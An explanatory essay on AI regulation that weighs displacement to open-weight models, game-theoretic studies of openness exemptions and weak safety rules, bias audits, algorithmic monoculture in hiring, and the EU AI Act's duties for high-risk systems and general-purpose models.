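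1. The law lifts some duties from developers that publish their weights.
2. Those duties would cost the developer more than publishing does.
3. The developer would otherwise have kept the weights private.
4. The model can do something that models already available for download cannot.

Many laws do not meet the first condition. Neither California's SB 53 nor Colorado's new act gives a developer much reason to publish its weights. The main real exemption is in the EU's AI Act, which frees some open models from documentation duties.

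### How much displacement a rule can withstand

Displacement can cancel a rule's benefit. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people use a companion chatbot and 1,000 of them come to serious harm each year. A new rule cuts the rate of harm by 40 per cent for those who stay, but a fifth of the users leave for unsupervised models.

Of the 80,000 people who stay, 480 are now harmed. If unsupervised models are 1.5 times as harmful as the original service, 300 of the 20,000 who left are also harmed, for a total of 780, and the rule has prevented 220 cases. If unsupervised models are three times as harmful, 600 of those who left are harmed and the total rises to 1,080, which is 80 more than before the rule. In both cases, a regulator that looked only at the regulated service would see harm fall from 1,000 cases to 480.

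More generally, let *r* be the cut in harm per use for people who stay, *s* the share of use that moves to unsupervised models, and *m* the harm per use there as a multiple of the original level. Total harm, as a fraction of its original level, is (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sm*. When *m* is greater than 1, the rule reduces total harm only if *s* is less than *r* / (*r* + *m* − 1). The table gives this limit on *s* for several cases.

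| Cut in harm for those who stay (*r*) | Limit if *m* = 1.5 | Limit if *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 29 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 44 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 55 per cent | 23 per cent |

A more effective rule can withstand more displacement, but it may also cause more displacement, because users may most dislike the restrictions that prevent the most harm. The formula, however, treats *r* and *s* as unrelated.

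It also assumes that the people who leave are average users. If their risk was already twice the average, the limit for *r* = 0.4 and *m* = 3 falls from 17 per cent to about 8 per cent. This could easily happen with a rule on self-harm or age checks, since it inconveniences vulnerable users most. On the other hand, some people will stop using chatbots altogether, which reduces harm, but they also lose whatever good the chatbot did them.

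The example leaves out harm to other people. Someone who learns to run an uncensored model for companionship can also use it for fraud, and average harm per use is a poor way to represent a small chance of catastrophe. The example also leaves out later effects, since users who have set up their own models may not return if the legislature relaxes the rule.

### When an exemption changes what a developer releases

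Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to work out when a developer would open a model to gain an exemption. Their game has two players: a *generalist*, which builds a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which fine-tunes it for a particular field. Openness runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). The game proceeds as follows:

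1. A regulator announces an openness threshold and a penalty for models below it. The penalty stands for the cost of the duties that closed models must meet, so it is also what the exemption is worth.
2. The generalist and the specialist bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how open to make the model.
4. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it. Improvements cost less when the model is more open, but the specialist then pays more of the running costs.

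By opening the model, the generalist gives up licensing and subscription revenue and takes on the work of preparing a release. In return it gains reputation and saves on hosting. Qiu and colleagues derive a condition under which the generalist keeps the model closed:

*p* < *θ*(*δα*₁ + *α*₀ − *εα*₁ − *cα*₁)

The penalty is *p* and the threshold is *θ*. The model's performance is *α*₀ before fine-tuning and *α*₁ afterwards. The generalist's share of revenue is *δ*. Per unit of performance, its reputational gain is *ε* and the hosting cost is *c*. The bracket is therefore the net cost of opening the model completely, which is lost revenue plus preparation costs, minus the reputational gain and the savings on hosting. The threshold determines how much of that cost the generalist must bear.

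A strict definition of openness weakens the incentive to release a model, because the developer must disclose more to get the same exemption. A law that exempts any model with public weights encourages release more strongly than one that also requires developers to publish the training data and code. Someone worried about proliferation harm might therefore prefer the strict definition. Many advocates of open-source software would too, though for different reasons.

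The condition also implies that it usually takes a larger penalty to make a developer open a better model, because the developer has more revenue to lose. Developers of weaker models should therefore be the first to use an exemption. This limits the danger, because people can often already download something better.

Qiu and colleagues give a numerical example with a weak model, whose starting performance is 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model almost entirely closed and the specialist barely improves it. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model just enough to qualify, and the specialist raises the model's performance to 0.27. Both firms' payoffs rise, the generalist's from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109.

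With these numbers, the formula predicts that the generalist will open the model only if the penalty is at least 0.11, but in the example the generalist opens it at 0.05. The formula's threshold is too high because it uses the same final performance whether the model is open or closed, while in the example opening the model greatly improves the final product. Comparing the generalist's payoffs directly shows that a penalty of about 0.035 would be enough. An exemption may therefore lead developers to open their models at lower penalties than the formula suggests, at least when other firms can greatly improve a weak model.

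In other cases the exemption does not make models more open. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed, which leaves both firms worse off. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the generalist may withdraw from the market. A developer that would have met the threshold anyway only gets lighter duties, which is probably true of the Chinese companies that already publish their best models.

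Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between generalists. They treat openness as generally beneficial, so an outcome they count as a success could be a proliferation harm. Competition matters because a developer may publish its weights to undercut a rival, regardless of the law. They show that better models have tended to be more closed in practice, as their theory predicts, but the same pattern would appear if developers simply wanted to protect their most valuable products.

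### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), by three of the same researchers, again models a generalist and a specialist, but here the firms choose how much to invest in safety. The generalist invests first and the specialist adds to its work. A safer product earns more revenue, which the firms share. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.

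Their main finding is that a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Without a standard, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however much the generalist has provided, so the generalist loses revenue if it does less. With one, the specialist has to reach the required level even if the generalist has done very little, so the generalist can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

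In their example, the product has a safety level of 0.50 without regulation, and a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist reduces it to 0.49. The loss can be larger if the firms always divide revenue equally and cannot renegotiate. By the same equations, a minimum of 0.38 then leads the generalist to cut its investment from 0.25 to zero, and the final product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

The effect disappears once the minimum reaches the unregulated level. Regulating both firms can work much better. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and both firms earn more, because each can rely on the other to meet its minimum.

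Laufer and colleagues do not model the release of weights, but their result matters for spread because the specialist's safety work protects only the specialist's customers. If someone steals the generalist's model, or the generalist publishes it, other users get a version without that work. In the equal-shares case, that version has no safety investment.

Several of their assumptions are doubtful for the uses that concern regulators most:

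- **Revenue rises with safety.** If customers paid nothing extra for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, and a weak minimum could only help. Hiring and health insurance may be close to this, since the people who suffer from a bad tool do not choose it.
- **The specialist cannot reduce safety.** It can only keep or add to what the generalist provides. With open weights, a specialist can also strip safeguards out.
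- **Firms always comply.** New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that many may not. A generalist is less able to rely on the specialist's work if the specialist can ignore the rule.
- **Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.** Laufer and colleagues use quadratic costs, and they expect the result to hold for steeper cost curves too. This seems the least troubling assumption.

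The theory was tested on 49,686 simulated games, not on real firms. It gives a reason to doubt weak rules that apply only to deployers, but it is not evidence that any existing law has reduced safety.

### Evidence that users move

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards places that nobody monitors. It offers three main signs of this. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. And when the research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

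None of this evidence measures how people respond to rules on commercial use. The smugglers were evading export controls. Hugging Face would probably have grown without any regulation, and many of its models are small variations on others. Gartner's figure is the most relevant because it shows that people often ignore a ban on a convenient tool. But employers rather than regulators imposed these bans, and public AI tools include hosted services such as ChatGPT, so an employee who breaks the ban may still be using a supervised model.

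In a closer case, five Chinese state agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026 for AI services that simulate human personality and emotional interaction. The rules, in force since 15 July, forbid companies from encouraging emotional dependence or offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Several large companies restricted or shut down characters that users had created, while others adjusted their services and kept them running.

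*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 discussion threads about these changes on the Chinese social network RedNote. Some users copied their companion's description and conversation history to another platform. Others rebuilt the companion by paying for direct access to a model or running one on their own computer. Users also shared export tools and instructions to help each other. One person was learning technical skills and saving money in the hope of keeping a companion available.

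Displacement therefore does happen, but users met several obstacles. One user who was advised to rebuild a companion locally replied that they had no computer. Others found that a transferred companion had forgotten their shared past or seemed like a stranger, and some gave up. Many of those who moved remained within reach of Chinese regulators. For example, some users went from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao to Maoxiang, another ByteDance product.

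The value of *s* cannot be estimated from this study because Yuan and colleagues did not estimate how many people moved, and people upset enough to post about losing a companion are probably more likely than others to try to save it. They also do not claim that the rules caused any particular shutdown, and some users suspected that companies had commercial motives.

One user commented that they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue. This suggests that a rule that adds an inconvenience may drive away far fewer people than one that leads a company to close the service.

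### Other reasons for choosing open models

A rise in the use of open models after a new law would not prove that the law caused it, because people have many other reasons to use them. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, along with their comments, on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members complained that companies changed hosted models without notice and broke programs that relied on them. They also wanted to keep personal data private, and one needed a local model to protect therapy patients' confidentiality. Another calculated that a job costing $400 through the cheapest hosted service took $20 of electricity at home.

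Many members also wanted fewer content filters, for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. This motive comes closest to displacement, since a law could require such filters. But companies also add filters to protect their reputations, so some users would seek unfiltered models even without a law.

Members found open models hard to install and often weaker than hosted ones. These obstacles have probably shrunk since early 2025, which would make displacement easier now.

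Members of the forum mainly discussed regulation as a threat to open models. Some thought companies were releasing weights to get ahead of legislation, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once the weights are public. If they were right, the expectation of a law could encourage release even without an exemption. However, these members were guessing at companies' motives.

In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a survey of technology use at companies, leaders cited high performance, ease of use and lower costs as reasons for using open-source AI. These reasons would exist without any law on AI. More than three-quarters of respondents expected to increase their use of open-source AI.

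Privacy is harder to separate from regulation. ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* reports research by market analysts IDC in which half of the respondents in regulated sectors called full control of their models and data "critical". Data protection law probably explains some of this demand. But a hospital that runs a model on its own computers to protect patient records is trying to comply with the law rather than avoid it.

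Price had surprisingly little effect on which models developers used in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens (short pieces of text), although they cost on average six times as much as open ones. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, open models had about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release.

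Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have stayed because of switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models. If a sixfold price difference did not make them switch, a small compliance cost added to hosted services would probably not have made many switch either.

Customers may now be more willing to switch. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. His method may differ from Nagle and Yue's, but the change is too large to ignore. He found that use jumped when developers launched new models, which suggests that better models contributed more to the change than new laws did.

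OpenRouter also has limits as a measure of displacement. It handled just under 1 per cent of the market in Nagle and Yue's study, and its data do not cover models that people run on their own computers. The open models it offers run on commercial providers' machines, so customers who choose them may still be within reach of supervision.

A better test will be possible after 1 January 2027, when the new Colorado and California rules on automated decisions take effect. Researchers could compare companies in those states with similar companies elsewhere, before and after that date. If use of downloaded models rose faster where the rules applied, regulation would be a more likely cause than price or performance, which change everywhere at once.

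### Deployers remain liable

Even if such a test shows that companies switch to downloaded models, switching may not free them from the rules. It undermines a rule only if the rule doesn't cover downloaded models, and most rules for high-impact settings apply to the deployer, whichever model it uses. Airbnb, which the House chairs investigated for using Chinese models, is still subject to consumer and discrimination law when it runs them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* itself points out that deployers of modified models are liable for defects under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

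In the worked example's terms, a lender that switches to a downloaded model does not count towards *s*, because the rule still applies to it. This is a good answer to the claim that regulating hiring, lending or medicine will push AI use beyond the reach of the rules. It is a much weaker answer for companion chatbots and image generators, where the rule usually applies to the company providing the service and an individual can use a downloaded model instead.

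Rules on commercial use leave a gap even among employers. A recruiter might paste CVs into a private chatbot against company policy, as Gartner's survey suggests many employees would. The employer cannot audit a tool it does not know about, though it may be liable for any discrimination that results.

Holding deployers liable also does not remove a developer's incentive to publish its weights under an openness exemption. If the developer publishes them to avoid its own duties, banks and hospitals that use the model will still have theirs, but anyone else can download the model too.

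## How limits on spread can worsen commercial harms

A government that restricts the release of weights to limit the spread of capable models might keep some of them from criminals but leave job applicants, borrowers and patients worse off. Researchers may find fewer faults in models they cannot download, customers may have to rely on fewer suppliers, and officials may concentrate on the largest models while small ones cause serious harm. Guha and colleagues call these value conflicts.

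### Outside scrutiny

Some people want limits on open models because they fear that AI might one day destroy humanity. Guha and colleagues point out that such limits can make it harder for researchers to find and reduce bias, a harm that exists now. They also observed in 2023 that a significant part of what people understood about large models came from research on open ones.

A restriction hides faults that hurt customers only if access to the weights would reveal something that ordinary testing misses, the faults affect real decisions, and researchers have no other way to get the same access.

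A tester with *black-box* access can only send a model inputs and study its outputs, while one with *white-box* access can also fine-tune the model and read or alter its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box testing misses too much. Nobody can try every input, so testers must guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without removing the underlying fault.

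Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, carried out an audit that needed the weights. They looked for hidden bias in three open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families:

1. They gave each model sentences typical of an expert and sentences typical of a beginner, and recorded the activations.
2. They subtracted the beginners' average from the experts' average. The result was a pattern that the model associates with expertise.
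3. They measured how strongly this pattern appeared when a user asked a work question and mentioned their sex, race or income.
4. They strengthened or reversed the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

The pattern affected decisions. Given 111 CVs for an IT job, the smallest model normally recommended hiring 49.6 per cent of the candidates. This rose to 74.6 per cent when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fell to 24.8 per cent when they reversed it. The same model also rated White and Black users as more expert than Hispanic and Asian users.

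However, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, so the audit found a possible source of bias rather than biased hiring. Even the evidence of hidden bias is mixed, because Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences by race or gender in the caption to their main chart. They suggest that fine-tuning or unusual prompts could bring out hidden bias, which would make such an audit a useful warning, but they did not test this.

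Researchers can find a lot of bias without the weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked hosted and open models to screen CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or sex. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates, the reverse of what Wilson and Caliskan had found with other models and a different task. Employers therefore need to test a model in the setting where they will use it, whether or not they have the weights.

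Karvonen and Marks did need internal access to repair the bias. Telling the models not to discriminate had failed in the realistic tests, so they found the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and sex, and shifted the activations to a neutral midpoint along each direction while the model was running. This usually cut the gap to less than 1 per cent and always to less than 2.5 per cent. An employer with a downloaded model could do this itself, but a customer of a hosted service would have to persuade the provider to do it. Restricting release may therefore hinder customers from fixing bias more than it hinders researchers from finding it.

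Some research on open models uses only their outputs. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six open models and found that assertive wording in a job advertisement lowered the scores the models gave to female candidates. Testing a hosted model would have produced the same kind of evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how a system would behave in practice.

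Auditors can have privileged access to a model that nobody else can download, which is the best reply to the worry about scrutiny. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that they say lets auditors use every technique full access allows, except copying the model's weights. A developer could also show auditors its training data and internal test results, which many open-weight releases leave out, so a good audit of a closed model might reveal more than releasing it would.

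*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows what research with privileged access can achieve. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model used the results to decide whether to recommend them. The vendor could not edit or veto the research.

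When all positions were pooled, pymetrics' models recommended Black applicants at 90 per cent of the rate for White applicants, well above the 80 per cent guideline. The vendor's own researchers had also pooled the data and found nothing to prompt an investigation. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data fell below the guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. The researchers needed the applicants' records to find this, so published weights would not have been enough.

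Companies can refuse to give researchers privileged access. Bommasani and colleagues worry that findings like theirs will discourage other vendors from sharing data. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. The case for privileged access is therefore convincing mainly where the law compels companies to grant it, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider a similar rule for hiring algorithms. Even then, someone has to decide which researchers qualify, whereas anyone can examine a model that is available to download.

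### Several employers, one model

If only a few firms are allowed to supply capable models, more of their customers are likely to use the same one. Researchers call this an *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop. A fault in the model could affect the same people at every organization that uses it.

Suppose 1,000 suitable candidates all apply to the same three employers, and each employer's screening model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of suitable candidates. The table compares the outcome when the employers use three models whose mistakes are unrelated with the outcome when they share one model.

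| Wrong rejections per candidate | Candidates, with three unrelated models | Candidates, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Both cases produce 300 wrong rejections. Only one candidate is wrongly rejected by every employer when the models are unrelated, compared with 100 when the employers share a model. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find a 10 per cent error rate in both cases and miss this difference.

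*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the more components hiring systems share, the more often they will reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics records to look for this pattern in real decisions. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied to ten.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied to each position. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications. They ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that chance was enough to explain the repeated rejections there. The contrast suggests that relying on a single vendor contributed to people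 being rejected everywhere, though the two datasets covered different jobs and countries.

Only 42 of the pymetrics models served more than one company. Far more often, the models differed but used the same information about the applicant, because the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. When the researchers ran 495 models on a sample of 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every kind of job. If they applied only for jobs connected to those they had chosen, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

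Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. They also studied only one vendor, whose games may work quite differently from software that reads CVs.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who don't get one. They imagine three candidates for two jobs, ranked at random. Each candidate has a one in three chance of getting neither job, whether the two firms share a ranking or use different ones. On this view, the 100 people in the table who fail everywhere lose jobs that other candidates gain.

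This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is less reassuring to someone the same fault excludes every time they look for work. It also applies less well to lending, because a bank can usually lend to everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm accepts everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people will succeed when the firms use different algorithms.

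Patients do not compete for a correct diagnosis either. Hundreds of hospitals used the faulty sepsis tool on the California committee's list, and going to a second hospital with the same tool would have done little to protect a patient from its mistakes.

### Whether restricting release reduces variety

Hiring software became concentrated among a few vendors without any limit on release. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, were using algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. One reason, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Open-weight models lower that cost, so restricting them could keep employers and hospitals dependent on a few vendors.

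But open release can also create a monoculture. If thousands of employers fine-tune the same downloaded model, they may all inherit the same fault even though they have no vendor in common. *Algorithmic Pluralism* warns that adapting one general-purpose model to many uses can standardise errors. Applicants benefit from open release only if employers have several good models available and do not all choose the same one.

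A government might also require a licence to develop or supply capable models. Guha and colleagues review what licensing and approval have done in other industries, and the results are mixed:

- **Medicines.** Bringing a new drug to market in the United States cost a median of $985 million between 2009 and 2018. This includes research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval alone.
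- **Medical devices.** New high-risk devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers.
- **Occupations.** A White House report from 2015 found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations. Studies of health occupations found that the quality of care improved after licensing began, but other research suggests that stricter requirements bring smaller and smaller gains.

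Requiring a licence only for the most expensive models would probably exclude few firms, because any firm that could afford the training could afford to apply. Requiring one for cheaper models too could exclude many firms, and experience with licensing in other occupations gives little reason to expect that very strict requirements would improve quality enough to make up for this.

A regulator can, however, supervise a few suppliers more easily than many. Bommasani and colleagues learned about 156 employers from a single vendor. Correcting a shared model can also help applicants at every employer that uses it at once. Hedden and Raghavan think discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than many interacting ones.

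This is a strong reply if a regulator inspects the supplier and can act on what it finds. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long breakdown at a vendor like HireVue could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers. An order to suspend a faulty model could do the same, so a regulator might hesitate to issue one.

### Small models and limited attention

A compute threshold is a poor guide to a model's effect on a borrower or job applicant. Suppose a lender trains a simple scoring model on 100,000 past loans, using 50 facts about each borrower, and goes through the data 1,000 times. At six operations per fact on each pass, the training takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶, more than three quadrillion times as many.

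The pymetrics models show that small systems can affect many applicants. The vendor trained each model on the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff, along with random profiles from its database. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have passed if the models for positions that fell short of the guideline had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one.

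Lowering the threshold far enough to include such models would be impractical. Guha and colleagues noted in 2023 that Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models, and that registering even a small proportion of them could overwhelm a regulator. The site has since grown many times larger.

A frontier law that leaves out small lending models increases harm to borrowers only if work on large models takes staff, money or political effort that would otherwise have gone into supervising lenders. Regulators have few resources to spare. Fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government in 2022, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half a full-time employee to enforce its new AI act at first.

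Guha and colleagues also describe a register of clinical trials whose rules regulators did little to enforce. In one sample, almost 55 per cent of trials had violated federal reporting requirements, but officials had avoided imposing penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day.

These examples show that regulators are short of capacity, but they do not show that frontier laws caused the shortage. California has both SB 53 and new rules on automated decisions, so passing one did not prevent the other. Enforcement of one could still suffer, and a state with a smaller budget might have to choose between them.

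The usual reply is that different agencies can do the two jobs. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), recommends giving more powers to the agencies that already regulate AI products instead of creating a new one for all of AI. The two jobs also require different skills and resources. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network takes security specialists and a lot of computing power, whereas checking a hiring tool's impact ratios takes applicants' records and simple arithmetic.

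That answers much of the concern about technical staff, but separate agencies may still compete for the same budget, and their bills may compete for the same legislators' time. The concern would be more serious if a government gave both jobs to one new agency, whose leaders might understandably put a possible catastrophe ahead of thousands of unfair loan refusals.

### When restricting release costs little

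How much harm a restriction does depends largely on how many models it covers and how long it lasts. Suppose a government delays the release of one new model for three months because tests show that it can carry out serious cyberattacks. Employers and hospitals can keep using the open models they already have, and researchers can keep studying them. If auditors also get full access to the withheld model, the delay reduces scrutiny only a little. The delay does little harm to customers, even if the model would have added only a modest marginal risk.

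A permanent restriction on every model above a low threshold would worsen commercial harms much more. If foreign developers did not release open models above the threshold, the open models still available would fall further behind each year, and most buyers would turn to the few suppliers with better ones. Researchers without privileged access could examine only older models that fewer and fewer companies used. A hospital that wanted to repair a model's bias itself, or keep patient records on its own computers, would have to accept a weaker model.

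Neither restriction would affect the lender that trains a small scoring model on its own records. Its borrowers would be no safer, and they would be worse off only if a restriction took staff or money from the agency that supervises the lender.

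## The European Union's AI Act, a single law with both targets

The European Union's AI Act covers both the lender's small scoring model and the largest general-purpose models, under different rules. The rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for, even if its training took little computation. The rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on how much computation the developer used. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties that address commercial harm.

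### High-risk systems

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It also classes two groups of AI systems as *high-risk*. The first group consists of safety components of products that already need outside inspection, such as certain medical devices. The second consists of systems for listed purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, border control and policing.

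Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias, write documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider certifies its own compliance without needing an outside inspector's approval. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and supervise the results.

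A provider can exempt a listed system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider has to write down its assessment and register the system, so outsiders can check this decision more easily than employers' similar judgements under New York City's audit law. The provider cannot exempt a system that profiles individuals, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

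These duties apply even to systems that are given away. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that the exemption does not cover high-risk or prohibited systems.

### General-purpose models

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines state how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only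 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers of the most advanced models have additional duties because the Act classifies these models as a source of *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable or has a similar impact.

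A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold. It can know this before training starts, because developers plan their computing in advance. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has risks that somebody must manage.

A better argument would be that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the best models, so the standard rises as those models improve. This fits proliferation harm poorly, because a model that can help someone break into a bank is just as useful for that after a better one appears. The developer of an open-weight model several months behind might have a stronger case for leaving the class than the developer of the newest hosted model,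 although the Commission would also consider how far the model's training compute exceeded the threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to examine four dangers in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
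- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over the model.

Companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and deploy a model only if the risk is below that level. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard just before a launch, but the company still chooses the standard.

The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test such a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This exception avoids needless retesting, but if companies could keep comparing each model with the last, small increases in risk could add up, as with marginal risk.

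According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on their models, because these models are hard to monitor after release.

### What an open model escapes

The Act's openness exemption removes three duties, all concerned with documentation or representation.

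| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model that qualifies for the exemption | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
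| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act treats publication as a partial substitute for documentation because anyone can examine the published material. The copyright and training-content duties still apply because little can be learned about the training data from the weights.

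Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify. The developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. By the European Commission's reading, a provider loses the exemption if it:

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use
- requires a separate licence from companies with many users
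- offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there
- makes people buy support in order to use the model
- collects personal data in exchange for access, except strictly for security.

These conditions exclude some models that anyone can download, such as those under the new Chinese licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The distinction matters little to the risk of misuse, because a criminal can use the weights regardless of the licence.

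But a licence can forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate. The provider can also verify users' identities if it does not discriminate unfairly. These allowances are sensible but may achieve little. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

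Under the formal model of openness rules, the exemption probably does little to encourage dangerous releases, because developers escape only some paperwork and the cost of a representative. The exemption doesn't apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The main danger is a model that can cause serious harm but was trained with less computation than that. This is becoming more likely as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of training. The Commission could designate such a model, but the new duties would achieve little if the weights were already public.

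### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Thousands of companies fine-tune open-weight models, and the Act does not define exactly when one of them becomes responsible for the modified model. The European Commission considers a company the provider of a modified model if the company significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

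If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must also test it and reduce its risks.

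The test spares small companies a burden they could hardly bear, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. The test is much less suitable for detecting the removal of safeguards. If time is a fair guide to computation, the developers who retrained Qwen 2 72b used roughly a thousandth of the limit. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and reposts it would normally fall far below the limit too. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant.

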